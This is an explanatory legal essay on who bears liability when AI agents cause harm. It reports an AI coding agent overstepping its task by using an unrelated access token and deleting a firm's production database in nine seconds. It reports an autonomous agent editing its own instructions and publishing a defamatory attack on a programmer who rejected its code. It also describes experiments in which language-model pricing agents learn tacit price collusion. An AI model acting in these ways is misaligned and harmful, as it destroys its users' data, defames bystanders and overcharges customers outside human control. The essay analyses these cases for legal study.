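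The test works reasonably well for software like B2C2's. The judges stressed that the programs were deterministic, and Boonen had typed in the figure of 10 bitcoin himself. But neither Heyneman nor anyone at the company that built the agent chose the figure of 24,000 francs.

This may not matter for Heyneman, because his case depends on what a human, the businessman, knew. But the test fails when the side using an AI agent benefits from the mistake. Suppose a hotel mistakenly advertises a 2,000-franc room for 20 francs, and an AI agent books it while its user sleeps. A guest who spotted the error and booked at once would probably lose the bargain. The agent's user didn't spot anything, and the programmers had never heard of the hotel, so a court that considered only what these people knew would have to let the user keep the room, even if the agent's recorded reasoning included the words "obvious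 pricing error, book before they fix it". People could then profit from other people's mistakes by making sure that only their software detected them.

A court could look at the user's instructions instead. If he told the agent to look for pricing errors, he knew well enough what it would find. But this doesn't help when the user asked only for a cheap room. Lord Mance, the dissenting judge in *Quoine*, proposed a better test. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened, and he considered it obvious that such a trader would have recognised a serious error. This test works whether a programmer, a user or nobody chose the price. But it creates uncertainty, because traders want to know that a completed trade will stand, and the test lets a judge undo it.

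American law is already closer to Lord Mance's view. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts lets a mistaken party out of a contract if the other side had reason to know of the mistake, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. In *Donovan v. RRL Corp.* (2001), California's Supreme Court released a car dealer from an advertisement that offered a Jaguar for $25,995 instead of the intended $37,995. But the rule doesn't protect someone who took the risk of the mistake, and someone who lets software negotiate overnight with no spending limit has probably taken it. Lee's advice in The Star is to let an AI agent draft any number of emails but send none without approval, and Heyneman would need to explain why he hadn't done the same.

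### Nine seconds

Heyneman might have tried to recover his money from the company that supplied the agent. The value of such a claim depends on the supplier's standard terms, and an incident in April 2026 shows that these may let a customer recover little.

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April, an AI agent deleted the company's production database, which held the live data its customers worked with. The next day, while the data was still missing, the company's founder, Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

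The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it hit a login mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It needed an access token, a kind of password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and says he had no warning that it could also delete data. The agent sent one command, which deleted the production data within nine seconds.

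The backups seemed to have gone too, except for a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of these customers. Crane contacted lawyers and spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Both accounts agree on the command and that the token was too powerful. Crane says Railway offered no way to limit tokens. Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed but accepts that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on Railway's website, but a deletion command sent directly by software took effect at once. Railway has since added the same delay to those commands. The backups had only appeared to be lost,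 and Railway restored everything. In 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026), Crane credits Railway's chief executive with recovering the data within 30 minutes of finding out, although Crane had earlier written that he alerted the chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion.

Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the database. It listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Crane calls this a confession, but it did not come from a person, and a model's later explanation of its own behaviour may be only a plausible guess. Railway's record of the command and the token is much better evidence.

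### What PocketOS could recover

PocketOS got its data back, so most of the lasting damage was the cost of a chaotic weekend. Lawyers would call much of it consequential loss, which is loss that results from the customer's particular circumstances, such as sales it could not make. Contract law has limited such claims since *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854), in which a carrier delivered a mill's broken crankshaft late. The court refused to make him pay for the mill's lost profits because he had not known the mill would stand idle without the part. That rule might not have stopped PocketOS from recovering its losses, because a company that hosts live databases knows its customers' businesses depend on them. The written terms are a far bigger obstacle to its claim.

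Under its September 2026 *Terms of Service*, Anysphere, the company that makes Cursor, supplies the product "as is", so it does not promise that Cursor is fit for its purpose. A customer who lets Cursor run commands without approval is "solely responsible" for the results, including data loss. Anysphere excludes liability for all consequential loss and caps its liability for everything else at the fees the customer paid in the previous six months or $100, whichever is greater. These terms do not apply to a company that has negotiated its own agreement with Anysphere, and the version in force in April may have differed. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, the January version also made users solely responsible for acting on the tool's output, but it sent disputes to arbitration, whereas the September version names courts in Texas.

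Crane points out that Cursor's documentation described guardrails that could stop commands from destroying a production environment. PocketOS might argue that this was a promise, or a misleading statement like Air Canada's. But saying that guardrails "can" stop such commands doesn't guarantee that they will, and Anysphere's terms include a clause stating that they are the entire agreement. A court would also expect a software company like PocketOS to read the contract, whereas Moffatt was a consumer with a simple question.

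PocketOS may have been on either Railway's standard terms or its enterprise terms. Railway's *Terms of Service* list, in summary form, a cap on damages and a duty for customers to defend Railway against certain claims. Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026), which is for larger customers, gives more detail. It requires customers to make their own backups and not to treat Railway as the only place they keep their data. Under that agreement, neither side is liable for the loss or recovery of data, and total liability cannot exceed twelve months' fees.

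PocketOS would normally have had no contract with Anthropic, because it used Claude through Cursor. Cursor's maker, Anysphere, would not recover much for the loss as Anthropic's customer either. ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability Cap* summarises Anthropic's commercial terms as excluding lost profits and lost data and capping liability for other losses at twelve months' fees. It counts similar clauses at 285 of the 352 platforms it follows, so a customer will not easily find a provider without a cap.

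Suppose a firm like PocketOS pays $200 a month for Cursor and $500 a month for Railway's enterprise service, and a database deletion costs it $150,000 in extra work, refunds and lost business.

| Provider | Highest possible recovery | Why it may get less |
|---|---|---|
| Anysphere (Cursor) | $1,200 (six months' fees) | The customer accepts the risk of automatic commands, and the terms exclude consequential loss |
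| Railway | $6,000 (twelve months' fees) | The agreement excludes liability for losing or recovering data |
| Anthropic | $0 | The firm has no contract with it |

The firm can recover at most $7,200, less than 5% of its loss. It could easily recover nothing, because the exclusions apply before the caps. Neither cap depends on how much damage the product can cause. If the firm had switched to a cheaper plan with the same powers a year earlier, its maximum recovery would have fallen.

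PocketOS's best chance of recovering more is an exception in Railway's agreement that lifts the limits for gross negligence. California law, which governs the agreement, defines this as a lack of even slight care, or an extreme departure from what a careful person would do. PocketOS could argue that Railway knew instant deletion was dangerous and protected customers who used the website, but not those whose software sent the command directly. Railway would answer that automated systems had long relied on commands taking effect at once, and that it kept separate backups and used them. Railway's conduct looks more like ordinary carelessness, if it was careless at all, and the limits still apply to ordinary carelessness.

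Providers have a reasonable argument for such terms. A company that charges $20 a month can't insure every customer's business, and Anysphere states in its terms that it would not offer the service without the limits. The customer knows what its data is worth and can keep a copy somewhere else. A firm that leaves its only recent backups with one host risks losing them even if it never uses an AI agent.

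This argument is weaker when the customer can't see the risk it is accepting. PocketOS did not know what its token could do, whereas Railway did. The providers' language also seems to date from a time when users decided what to do with the text a model produced. Anysphere calls its product's output "Suggestions", and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* class a model's outputs as the customer's content. The word "suggestion" fits poorly when an agent deletes a database before anyone sees its output.

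American courts usually enforce such limits between businesses. English courts have somewhat more freedom, because the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 lets them disregard an unreasonable exclusion in a company's standard terms, even when the customer is a business.

Providers can choose to accept more risk. ConductAtlas' *IP Indemnification by Anthropic* reports that Anthropic offers business customers an indemnity, a promise to defend them and cover their legal costs and damages if a third party sues them for infringing intellectual property through authorised use of its models. Railway's indemnity is also limited to intellectual property. Customers worried about copyright suits presumably demanded that protection, and they may eventually demand it for deleted data too. American Express has moved in this direction for shopping, telling CBS News that a new service for purchases through specified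 AI agents "will protect eligible customers from charges related to AI agent error". The company can afford to offer this partly because it decides which agents and customers qualify.

### People outside the contract

Under contract law, Heyneman probably owed the sponsorship fee, and PocketOS probably had to bear most of its own loss. Neither case leaves a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, because liability in contract doesn't depend on anyone having controlled or intended the outcome. The providers' terms assign the loss to the customer, who may be the party least able to prevent it.

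The rental firms had no contract with Anysphere, Railway or Anthropic. If PocketOS had promised them a working service, they could sue it without proving that it was careless, though it may have capped its liability too. Without a cap, PocketOS would owe its customers the full loss while recovering almost nothing from its suppliers. A family left without a car could in turn claim against the rental firm. Each claim passes the loss to the next company in the chain, until the terms of a contract stop it from going further.

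The rental firms could instead sue Railway in negligence. They never agreed to Railway's cap, so in principle they could recover more than PocketOS could, but the rule on pure economic loss would probably defeat their claim. If they did win, PocketOS might have to reimburse Railway, because Railway's enterprise agreement requires customers to indemnify it for losses that result from the customer's negligence, and the cap does not limit that obligation. PocketOS could therefore recover no more than a few thousand dollars from Railway and still owe it everything the rental firms had won.

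Birch is better placed than most outsiders because it was Alder's client. If Alder had promised to keep the design archive safe, Birch could sue for breach of contract without showing that anyone at Alder was careless or could have foreseen what the agent would do. Alder would then seek to recover its loss from the vendor, whose liability is capped at a few months' fees. If the folder had belonged to a stranger and been on Alder's system by accident, no contract would cover the loss, and the stranger would have to rely on tort.

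## An AI agent publishes an attack on a programmer: defamation and vicarious liability

In February 2026, an AI agent published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a programmer. He had no contract with the person running the agent and didn't know their name. His natural claim would be for defamation, the tort of damaging someone's reputation with a false statement. Under American law, liability for defamation depends partly on how careful the publisher was about the truth, and the person running this agent says they never read the article before it appeared.

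### The article and its operator

Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free tool for drawing charts in the programming language Python. He recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that AI-written contributions had strained the volunteers, so they required each one to involve a human who understood the code. An account called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to make matplotlib slightly faster. Shambaugh recognised the account as an AI agent and rejected the change. He had reserved the task for beginners learning how to contribute.

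The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets an AI model act on its own for days. The agent searched for information about Shambaugh and published a post of about 1,100 words on its blog, accusing him of prejudice and of trying to "protect his little fiefdom". Shambaugh says the post presented invented details as fact. The agent later posted an apology, but the attack stayed online.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location but chose not to publish them. In a statement that Shambaugh reproduces, the operator says they told the agent to fix bugs in scientific software and blog about the work. When the agent reported other people's comments, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator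 denies ordering the attack. After the complaints began, the operator told the agent to "act more professional" and left it running for six more days. One line of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which is probably missing the word "not", though a lawyer would certainly ask the operator about it.

A text file set the agent's personality. Its instructions included "Don't stand down" and, after a ban on being obnoxious or leaking private information, "Everything else is fair game." The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when some of the combative lines had appeared.

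Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. He thinks the exact degree of autonomy matters little to the public, but it would matter a great deal in court, where he would have to show that his version of events was more likely than not. By his own estimates, he would lose any claim that depended on the operator having ordered the attack.

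### A publisher who had not read the text

An American court would require a false and damaging statement of fact about Shambaugh, publication to someone else, and fault.

A defamation claim over most of the post might fail because the programmer would have to prove that the post was false. Nobody can prove or disprove that he rejected code because he felt insecure, and American law protects opinions of that sort, so a human could have legally written much of the same post. The invented details are a better basis for a claim, but each would have to be damaging as well as false.

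Publication is easier to prove, because under the Restatement (Second) of Torts a person can publish a statement negligently. The operator gave the agent a blog and told it to post often. A person can also become responsible by leaving a statement up. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), a California court held that a tavern owner could be liable for a message on the lavatory wall about a woman, because the bartender had not removed it promptly when her husband complained. Shambaugh could make a similar argument about the six days.

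The fault a plaintiff must prove depends on whether they are a public figure. A public figure must prove actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it. An operator can hardly doubt a post they haven't read, so not reading it is almost a complete defence against a public figure, unless the operator avoided reading it because they suspected what it said. A private person usually needs to prove only negligence, and failing to read the post may itself be negligent. A defendant can't turn someone into a public figure by attacking him, and Shambaugh was probably a private person when the post appeared, since he maintained a piece of software and had not sought a public role in arguments about AI.

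An editor who printed an article about a named man without reading it would look careless. Rathbun's operator would reply that they expected posts about bug fixes. Shambaugh's own analysis partly supports that reply. He finds the personality file strikingly ordinary, with none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards, and he knows of no earlier attack of this kind. A jury might therefore excuse this operator but blame a later one who had this attack as a warning.

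In the leading American case on AI and defamation, *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia judge ruled for the developer. ChatGPT had given a journalist false information that Mark Walters, a radio host, faced accusations of embezzlement. OpenAI won partly because the journalist had seen warnings about errors and did not believe the claim, and partly because Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent. Rathbun's post, however, was on a public blog, and some readers believed it. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where people had linked to its blog directly.

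Even so, he might recover very little. A private claimant who proves only negligence generally has to prove actual harm if the subject is of public concern, and Shambaugh thinks his quick reply limited the damage. He would also need a court order to identify the operator, and many courts first demand evidence that the claim is sound. He couldn't simply sue GitHub, which hosted the blog, because section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for what others post.

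### Google's own words

A German court has taken a much simpler approach to deciding whose words an AI system produces. On 28 May, Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google to stop repeating false claims about two publishing companies. The claims came from AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's AI writes above its search results. According to TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*, the summaries linked the companies to subscription traps based on information about unrelated businesses.

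German law treats an ordinary search engine as an indirect participant in other people's wrongs, so it has to act only once it learns of an obvious violation. Google argued that the same rule covered the summaries, but the court held Google directly responsible because the summaries were its own statements. They assessed the material in new words, under their own headings, and contained claims that none of the linked pages made. Google had also introduced and controlled the system. The court rejected the argument that users could check the links, since a summary that reads as a complete answer gives users little reason to check them.

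According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court also reasoned that treating the summaries as search results would leave victims without a remedy. If the linked pages never made the claim, their authors have nothing to correct.

The court could avoid the question of human fault because the companies sought an injunction. Under German law, an injunction against a false statement requires no proof of fault, whereas damages normally require intent or negligence. American courts are very reluctant to ban speech before a full trial. The Munich ruling is therefore a good precedent for getting a machine's false statement taken down, but a weaker one for recovering damages.

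Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, concludes that the principle applies beyond search and makes a company responsible for whatever its generative AI tells the public. That is a broad conclusion to draw from a provisional ruling by a trial court. Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026), and Germany's Federal Court of Justice is due to consider a related case. But Vetrugno cites earlier German decisions that reached similar results under other laws, including one about something a chatbot made up.

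The reasoning only partly fits Rathbun's operator. The operator chose to run the agent and could have deleted the post, but used other companies' models and had far less influence over their output than Google has over its summaries. TCI Law also doubts that Google can prevent every false statement in advance, because an AI that never said anything negative about a company could not warn anyone about a scam. An operator can take the easier step of reading a post about a named person before it goes online.

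### How vicarious liability works

An employer can be vicariously liable for an employee's libel even if it never read the libel and was careful in hiring and supervising the employee. The usual justifications are that the employer benefits from the work, is in a good position to prevent harm, and can more often afford to pay than the employee can.

A court first looks at control. If a newspaper sets a reporter's hours, gives her assignments and edits her work, she is an employee. If it buys a finished article from a freelancer who decides how to research and write it, she is probably an independent contractor, and the newspaper is not vicariously liable for what she does while producing it.

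The wrong must also fall within the scope of employment, which can include acts the employer forbade. In *Limpus v. London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a driver pulled across the road to block a rival bus, against written orders not to obstruct other buses. The company was liable because he was still doing his job, though badly. An employer usually remains liable when an employee makes a slight detour, such as a van driver going a few streets out of her way to buy lunch. The employer is not liable when an employee abandons the job for her own purposes, which is called a frolic, a term from *Joel v. Morison* (1834).

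Suppose Rathbun's operator had employed a programmer to fix bugs and blog about the work, and she had written the same post to pressure Shambaugh into accepting her code. If the post was defamatory, the operator would very likely be liable, because blogging was part of her job and she wanted her work to succeed. If she had instead used the blog to accuse her former husband of theft, that would be a frolic, meaning an act outside the scope of her employment.

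When software writes the post, a vicarious liability claim fails at the outset. Vicarious liability makes an employer answer for a wrong that an employee has committed. A human employee who wrote the post would have breached a duty to Shambaugh not to publish careless falsehoods about him. Software owes no legal duties, so it can't commit a wrong for the operator to answer for. Shambaugh is therefore worse off than if a human had written the post, unless he can show that the operator was careless.

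In a comment that Shambaugh quotes, the agent gave a different reason for rejecting the comparison with an employee. It wrote that a boss can retrain or dismiss a subordinate, but wrongly claimed that an operator can do little except add a line to the agent's instructions. An operator can demand approval for every post, take away the agent's login or switch it off, and few employers have that much control over anyone.

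### A legal agent that is not a person

One solution is to treat an AI agent as a legal agent without making it a legal person. Chopra and White proposed something like this for contracts, and an article in the *Canadian Journal of Law and Jurisprudence* also argues for legal agency without personhood.

*Operational Agency* describes an ugly precedent from ancient Rome, where masters were liable for deals their slaves made, even though slaves were not legal persons. A master who had ordered a deal owed the full amount, while one who had only given the slave a fund to manage owed no more than the fund was worth. When a slave stole or damaged something, the master could pay compensation or hand the slave over to the victim. Handing over software would be useless, because the operator could keep a copy.

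A court applying the idea to Shambaugh's case would ask whether a human who published the post would have been at fault. If so, it would treat the agent as having committed the wrong. The rest of the analysis would be the same as for the programmer. The idea would also help Birch, because Alder's agent deleted the archive while doing the job Alder had given it.

The drawback of vicarious liability is that a careful operator would be as liable as a careless one. Employers already accept this, but they can spread the cost across a business, and Rathbun's operator seems to have been running an unpaid experiment. American courts would also have to abandon the Restatement's position that a program can't be a legal agent. A legislature could make that change more simply by stating that operators are liable for an AI agent's conduct as if it were an employee's.

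### Objective standards

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, think courts can decide liability without asking what an AI agent intended. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), they warn that if liability depends on intention, people may escape it by using software that has none. They would use objective standards, such as reasonable care, strict liability or the presumption that people intend the foreseeable results of what they do. Since the software can't pay damages, these standards apply in practice to the people who design, deploy and use it.

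Defamation is one of Ayres and Balkin's main examples. The actual malice rule exists so that fear of lawsuits doesn't keep people from speaking about public questions, and a program has no such fear. They therefore compare an AI system that produces a libel to a badly designed product rather than to a careless journalist.

This would help Shambaugh even if a court called him a public figure, because he could argue that the operator failed to take reasonable steps to prevent false posts about named people. But operators are people, and fear of lawsuits can keep them from speaking. A blogger who uses an AI agent to publish her criticism of a senator is exercising her own free speech, and a judge should not remove the constitutional protection because software chose the words. Rathbun's operator has a weaker claim to that protection because he had no message about Shambaugh to convey, and many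 cases will fall between these two.

Product liability is an imperfect comparison because it normally covers injury and damage to property, not reputation. It is also hard to say whose product was defective, because the operator switched between models from several companies, and OpenClaw's default personality file encouraged the agent to have opinions and to rewrite the file. If Ayres and Balkin's standard is reasonable care, a victim will still get no compensation when everyone involved was careful.

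*Operational Agency* suggests a way to gather evidence about those people from the AI system's behavior. A court would treat the system's pursuit of goals as a proxy for human intent, its ability to predict consequences as a proxy for human foresight, and its safeguards as a proxy for the standard of care. A diagram of the causal links would then help the court divide the blame among developers, deployers and users.

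The first feature is misleading in this case. The agent persistently researched Shambaugh and wrote two long posts in quick succession, but that reveals almost nothing about what the operator wanted. The safeguards are much better evidence, since the operator had set up no approval step and kept telling the agent not to ask. A jury could consider those facts in an ordinary negligence case without treating them as a proxy for anything else.

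### Whether bad behaviour frees the operator

Yao discusses the Rathbun case and would classify each harmful step by the relationship between the human's plan and what the AI did.

| Relationship | Nearest existing rule | Who is mainly liable |
|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use: a human controls each step | Product defects and warnings | Depends on the defect or misuse |
| Joint planning: a human sets the goal and the AI agent chooses the means | Independent contractors | The developer or deployer, unless the user controlled or approved the means |
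| Autonomous drift: the AI agent pursues a goal nobody gave it | Frolic | The developer, under strict product liability |

Joint planning also includes the reverse arrangement, in which a human carries out an AI's advice. For these situations, such as a lawyer filing a brief that cites cases ChatGPT invented, Yao looks to the rules on professional negligence.

If courts applied the rule on independent contractors mechanically, it would reward operators for supervising their agents less. An operator who reads every draft has more control, and so more liability, than one who replies "you respond, dont ask me". With human contractors this is tolerable because the contractor is a separate business that the victim can sue. Yao limits the problem by also asking how much autonomy the operator knowingly granted and whether they ignored warning signs. But those questions are about the operator's own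 negligence, and a court could ask them without comparing the agent to a contractor.

Applying the frolic rule to AI agents creates a worse problem. An operator would remain liable for a detour, but Yao would release the operator from vicarious liability altogether once the agent has departed far enough from its task. The operator could therefore owe damages if the agent exaggerates in a blog post, but nothing if it drops its work to start a campaign against a stranger. The rule makes sense for an employee because she has a life outside her job and her victim can still sue her. An AI agent has no private business and no money to pay a victim, and it runs only because someone started it.

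Yao answers that the developer would pay instead, for building a system that could drift so far without checking with anyone. That may work when a company sells a finished product. It would do little for Shambaugh, because product liability has limits and it is hard to find a developer to blame for a free program that runs several companies' models.

It isn't even clear that the attack was a frolic. Yao thinks the agent moved towards drift when it turned from code to a personal attack. But under Yao's test, a step remains joint planning if it serves the human's goal by ordinary reasoning, even when the human never authorised it. Shaming a maintainer is a nasty way to get code accepted, but it serves that goal, much as blocking a rival bus serves a bus company's. The agent's second post, *Two Hours of War* (2026), is harder to place. Its list of next steps includes appealing to matplotlib's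 other maintainers, which serves the original task, and collecting evidence for "AI contributor rights", which nobody had asked for. The operator's liability should not depend on which of these two steps a judge finds more important.

Yao's most useful proposal is that courts rely on the interaction log, a record of the human's messages, the agent's reasoning and each action it took. A full log could show whether the operator ordered the attack, what the agent reported before publishing it, and who wrote "Don't stand down". Without one, Shambaugh had to rely on public evidence. He found that the agent had posted the attack eight hours into 59 hours of almost continuous activity, which suggests that no human was typing. He also noticed that the operator's statement used curly apostrophes and the agent's posts used straight ones.

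If a log is missing or incomplete, Yao would let a court draw conclusions against whoever controlled the logging, or require that party to disprove the claim. An operator then couldn't gain by deleting the record. The rule wouldn't help a victim who doesn't know whom to sue, and Shambaugh has called for rules that would let people trace an AI agent to its owner.

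## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high: competition law without an agreement

A full log could have shown whether anyone ordered the attack on Shambaugh. Logs may be much less useful to customers who overpay because two shops' pricing programs have each learned to keep prices high. The logs might show only that both shops wanted good profits and that the programs never exchanged a message. Competition law mainly punishes rivals for agreeing on prices, and these shops made no agreement.

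### Why a shop might not undercut its rival

Suppose two online shops sell similar bars of soap, which cost them $1 each. Every morning, each shop sets its price after seeing what the other charged the day before. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested AI agents as sellers using a demand formula that suits this example. Of every 100 possible customers, shop A sells to 100 × a ÷ (a + b + 1), where a = e^(4 × (2 − A's price)) and b is the same expression with B's price. The cheaper shop takes customers from its rival, and some people buy nothing if both shops are expensive.

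| | A's price | B's price | A's daily profit | B's daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | $1.47 | $1.47 | $22.29 | $22.29 |
| Both charge the monopoly price | $1.92 | $1.92 | $33.75 | $33.75 |
| A undercuts B | $1.66 | $1.92 | about $41 | about $20 |

At $1.47, neither shop can earn more by changing its price alone. At $1.92, the shops together earn as much as a single owner of both could, and customers buy 73 bars instead of 94.

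If the shops competed for only one day, A would undercut B and earn $41. But they compete every day. If B responds by charging $1.47 the next day and A has to follow, A earns about $63 over the two days, compared with $67.50 if it had kept its price unchanged. A therefore has no reason to undercut if it expects B to retaliate for even one day. Economists call this tacit collusion. Human managers can do it too, for instance at two petrol stations across the road from each other.

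### Programs that learned to retaliate

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple software can learn tacit collusion by trial and error. Its two simulated sellers used Q-learning. Each program kept a table of the estimated profit from charging each of 15 prices, given the prices both sellers had charged in the period before. The programs chose prices at random at first, updated their tables after each choice, and gradually settled on the prices with the highest estimated profit. They could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

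The researchers measured the result as a share of the possible gain from collusion:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A value of 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect monopoly. Two sellers averaged 0.85, which in the soap example would be about $32 a day for each shop. Three sellers averaged 0.64 and four averaged 0.56.

High profits alone would not prove collusion, since the programs might have failed to learn that undercutting pays. So the researchers forced one program to cut its price for one period. The other program cut its price in response, and both prices then rose back to the old level, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut lost money in more than 95% of cases. When the researchers removed the programs' memory of past prices, which made retaliation impossible, prices fell close to the competitive level. This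 is good evidence that the threat of retaliation kept prices high.

This result is weaker evidence about real shops. In a typical setting, the programs needed 850,000 periods to settle down, which would take about 19 months for a shop that changed its price every minute. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reports that some economists also suspect the programs explored too little to find the competitive price. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) paired seven other learning programs with one another and with copies of themselves, and 25 of the 28 pairings ended at competitive prices. Competition was harsher in that market because the cheapest seller won every customer, but the results still show that learning programs do not automatically collude.

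The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations do not announce that they use it, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred which ones did from sudden changes in behaviour, such as faster reactions to rivals. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), summarise the results in a shorter article, also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The software raised margins by about 15% on average, but not at stations without a local competitor. In places with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, and then by almost 40%, enough to raise a margin of 8 cents a litre to about 11.

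These results suggest weaker competition, because a program that was only better at predicting demand should also have helped stations without competitors. Stations in fully automated markets also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately. But the researchers could not see whether neighbouring stations used the same software, and they knew of no direct evidence that any petrol brand or software firm had behaved anti-competitively.

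### Language models as sellers

Language models avoid slow learning because they are already trained. In the main experiment by Fish and colleagues, two AI agents running GPT-4 set prices for 300 periods. The agents were told to maximise long-run profit and could see each other's past prices. They soon charged more than the competitive price.

The wording of the instructions strongly affected the results. Agents reminded not to do anything that would undermine profitability earned close to monopoly profits. Agents told that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales set lower prices, though still above the competitive level. A shopkeeper could write either instruction without thinking of collusion. A merchant might also ask the software whether it would collude, and when the researchers asked ChatGPT, it replied that it would not.

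The researchers also tested whether the agents were keeping prices high to avoid a price war. They rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and ran it again. The agent then set higher prices, and it set lower ones when they instead inserted a plan to undercut the competitor.

In February 2026, they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2. The average price was $1.79 and the average profit $27.19, so Δ was (27.19 − 22.29) ÷ (33.75 − 22.29), or 0.43. The newer model still overcharged customers, though it captured less than half of the possible gain.

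Real competitors rarely use identical software with identical goals, and three experiments from 2026 examined what happens when they differ. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that two matching agents built on a DeepSeek model charged 22% more than the competitive price. This markup fell to 10% when one agent pursued only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had no access to its rival's past prices. With five matching sellers, it was 3%.

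Lee's results are less reassuring. Lee tested markets of four sellers, using cheap models from four companies. Four Claude sellers captured 79% of the possible gain from collusion, four Gemini sellers 72% and four DeepSeek sellers 24%. Four GPT sellers captured none, but only because they priced above the monopoly level. Mixing the models did not reduce collusion on average, and adding Gemini tended to increase it. Regulators therefore can't rely on sellers using different models to protect customers.

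Bichler and colleagues found that the outcome also depends on how a business sets up the model. Agents that saw the raw history of rivals' prices and chose a new price every period could keep prices high, but agents that worked from summaries of their own profits and only occasionally updated a range of prices moved towards competition when they faced each other.

These experiments confirm that language models can quickly reach high prices without communicating, but they also show that AI sellers do not always collude. A business could unknowingly choose a set-up that raises prices across its whole market. Unlike an accidentally deleted database, this would make the business money.

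### The missing agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits any "contract, combination … or conspiracy" that restrains trade. Courts require an agreement between separate parties, and similar prices do not prove one. In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), the Supreme Court held that businesses do not conspire merely by behaving alike. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), it added that a claimant must allege facts that suggest an agreement rather than independent decisions.

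This rule makes sense because a petrol station owner can't ignore the price across the road, and a judge could hardly order her to set her price as if she had not seen it. But the soap shops' customers would lose under it. They could prove that both shops charged $1.92, and the shops would reply that each had bought its own software and told it to make money.

Other American rules offer little more. Section 2 of the Sherman Act covers monopolisation, but neither shop has a monopoly. The FTC can challenge "unfair methods of competition" without proving an agreement. It challenged makers of a petrol additive who had followed similar pricing practices, but lost on appeal in *du Pont v. FTC* (1984). The court required evidence that the practices had an anticompetitive purpose or lacked a legitimate business reason. A shop that automates its pricing to save staff time has a legitimate reason.

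EU law is somewhat wider, because Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also prohibits "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly cooperate without reaching an agreement. But companies may adapt to what they see their competitors doing. In the *Wood Pulp* case (1993), the EU's Court of Justice held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation. Two programs separately learning to keep prices high would be such an explanation. Clark and Ershov conclude that in most jurisdictions, a company that independently adopts pricing software breaks no competition statute.

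This gap existed before AI. Two human managers who watch each other's prices and keep their own high, without an agreement, are also acting lawfully. Software may make the gap matter more, because tacit collusion is hard for people to maintain, particularly among several sellers, while programs can watch every price and respond immediately.

A manager who discovers what the programs are doing and leaves them running probably commits no offence either. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official quoted by Fish and colleagues, has warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." His warning resembles California's bar on the autonomy defence, but neither creates the missing agreement.

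The answer could change if the agents talk to each other. Fish and colleagues mention an Andon Labs experiment in which AI agents communicated with each other to collude. If A's agent emailed B's agent to propose a price of $1.92 and B's agent accepted, the exchange would look very much like an agreement. Electronic agents can already form contracts that no individual has read, so a court might well attribute the exchange to the two shops. Criminal charges would be harder to bring, because *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) requires prosecutors to prove intent.

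### When competitors share the software

In the best-known lawsuits about pricing software, the claimants alleged that people had coordinated through a common supplier. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Tenants and the Justice Department accused landlords of giving the software private information about their rents and following its recommendations. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, with the supplier as the hub and its customers as the spokes. According to Keppo and colleagues, the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage targeted the use of competitors' non-public information. Their experiment partly supports this remedy, because prices fell when one agent could not see its rival's past prices.

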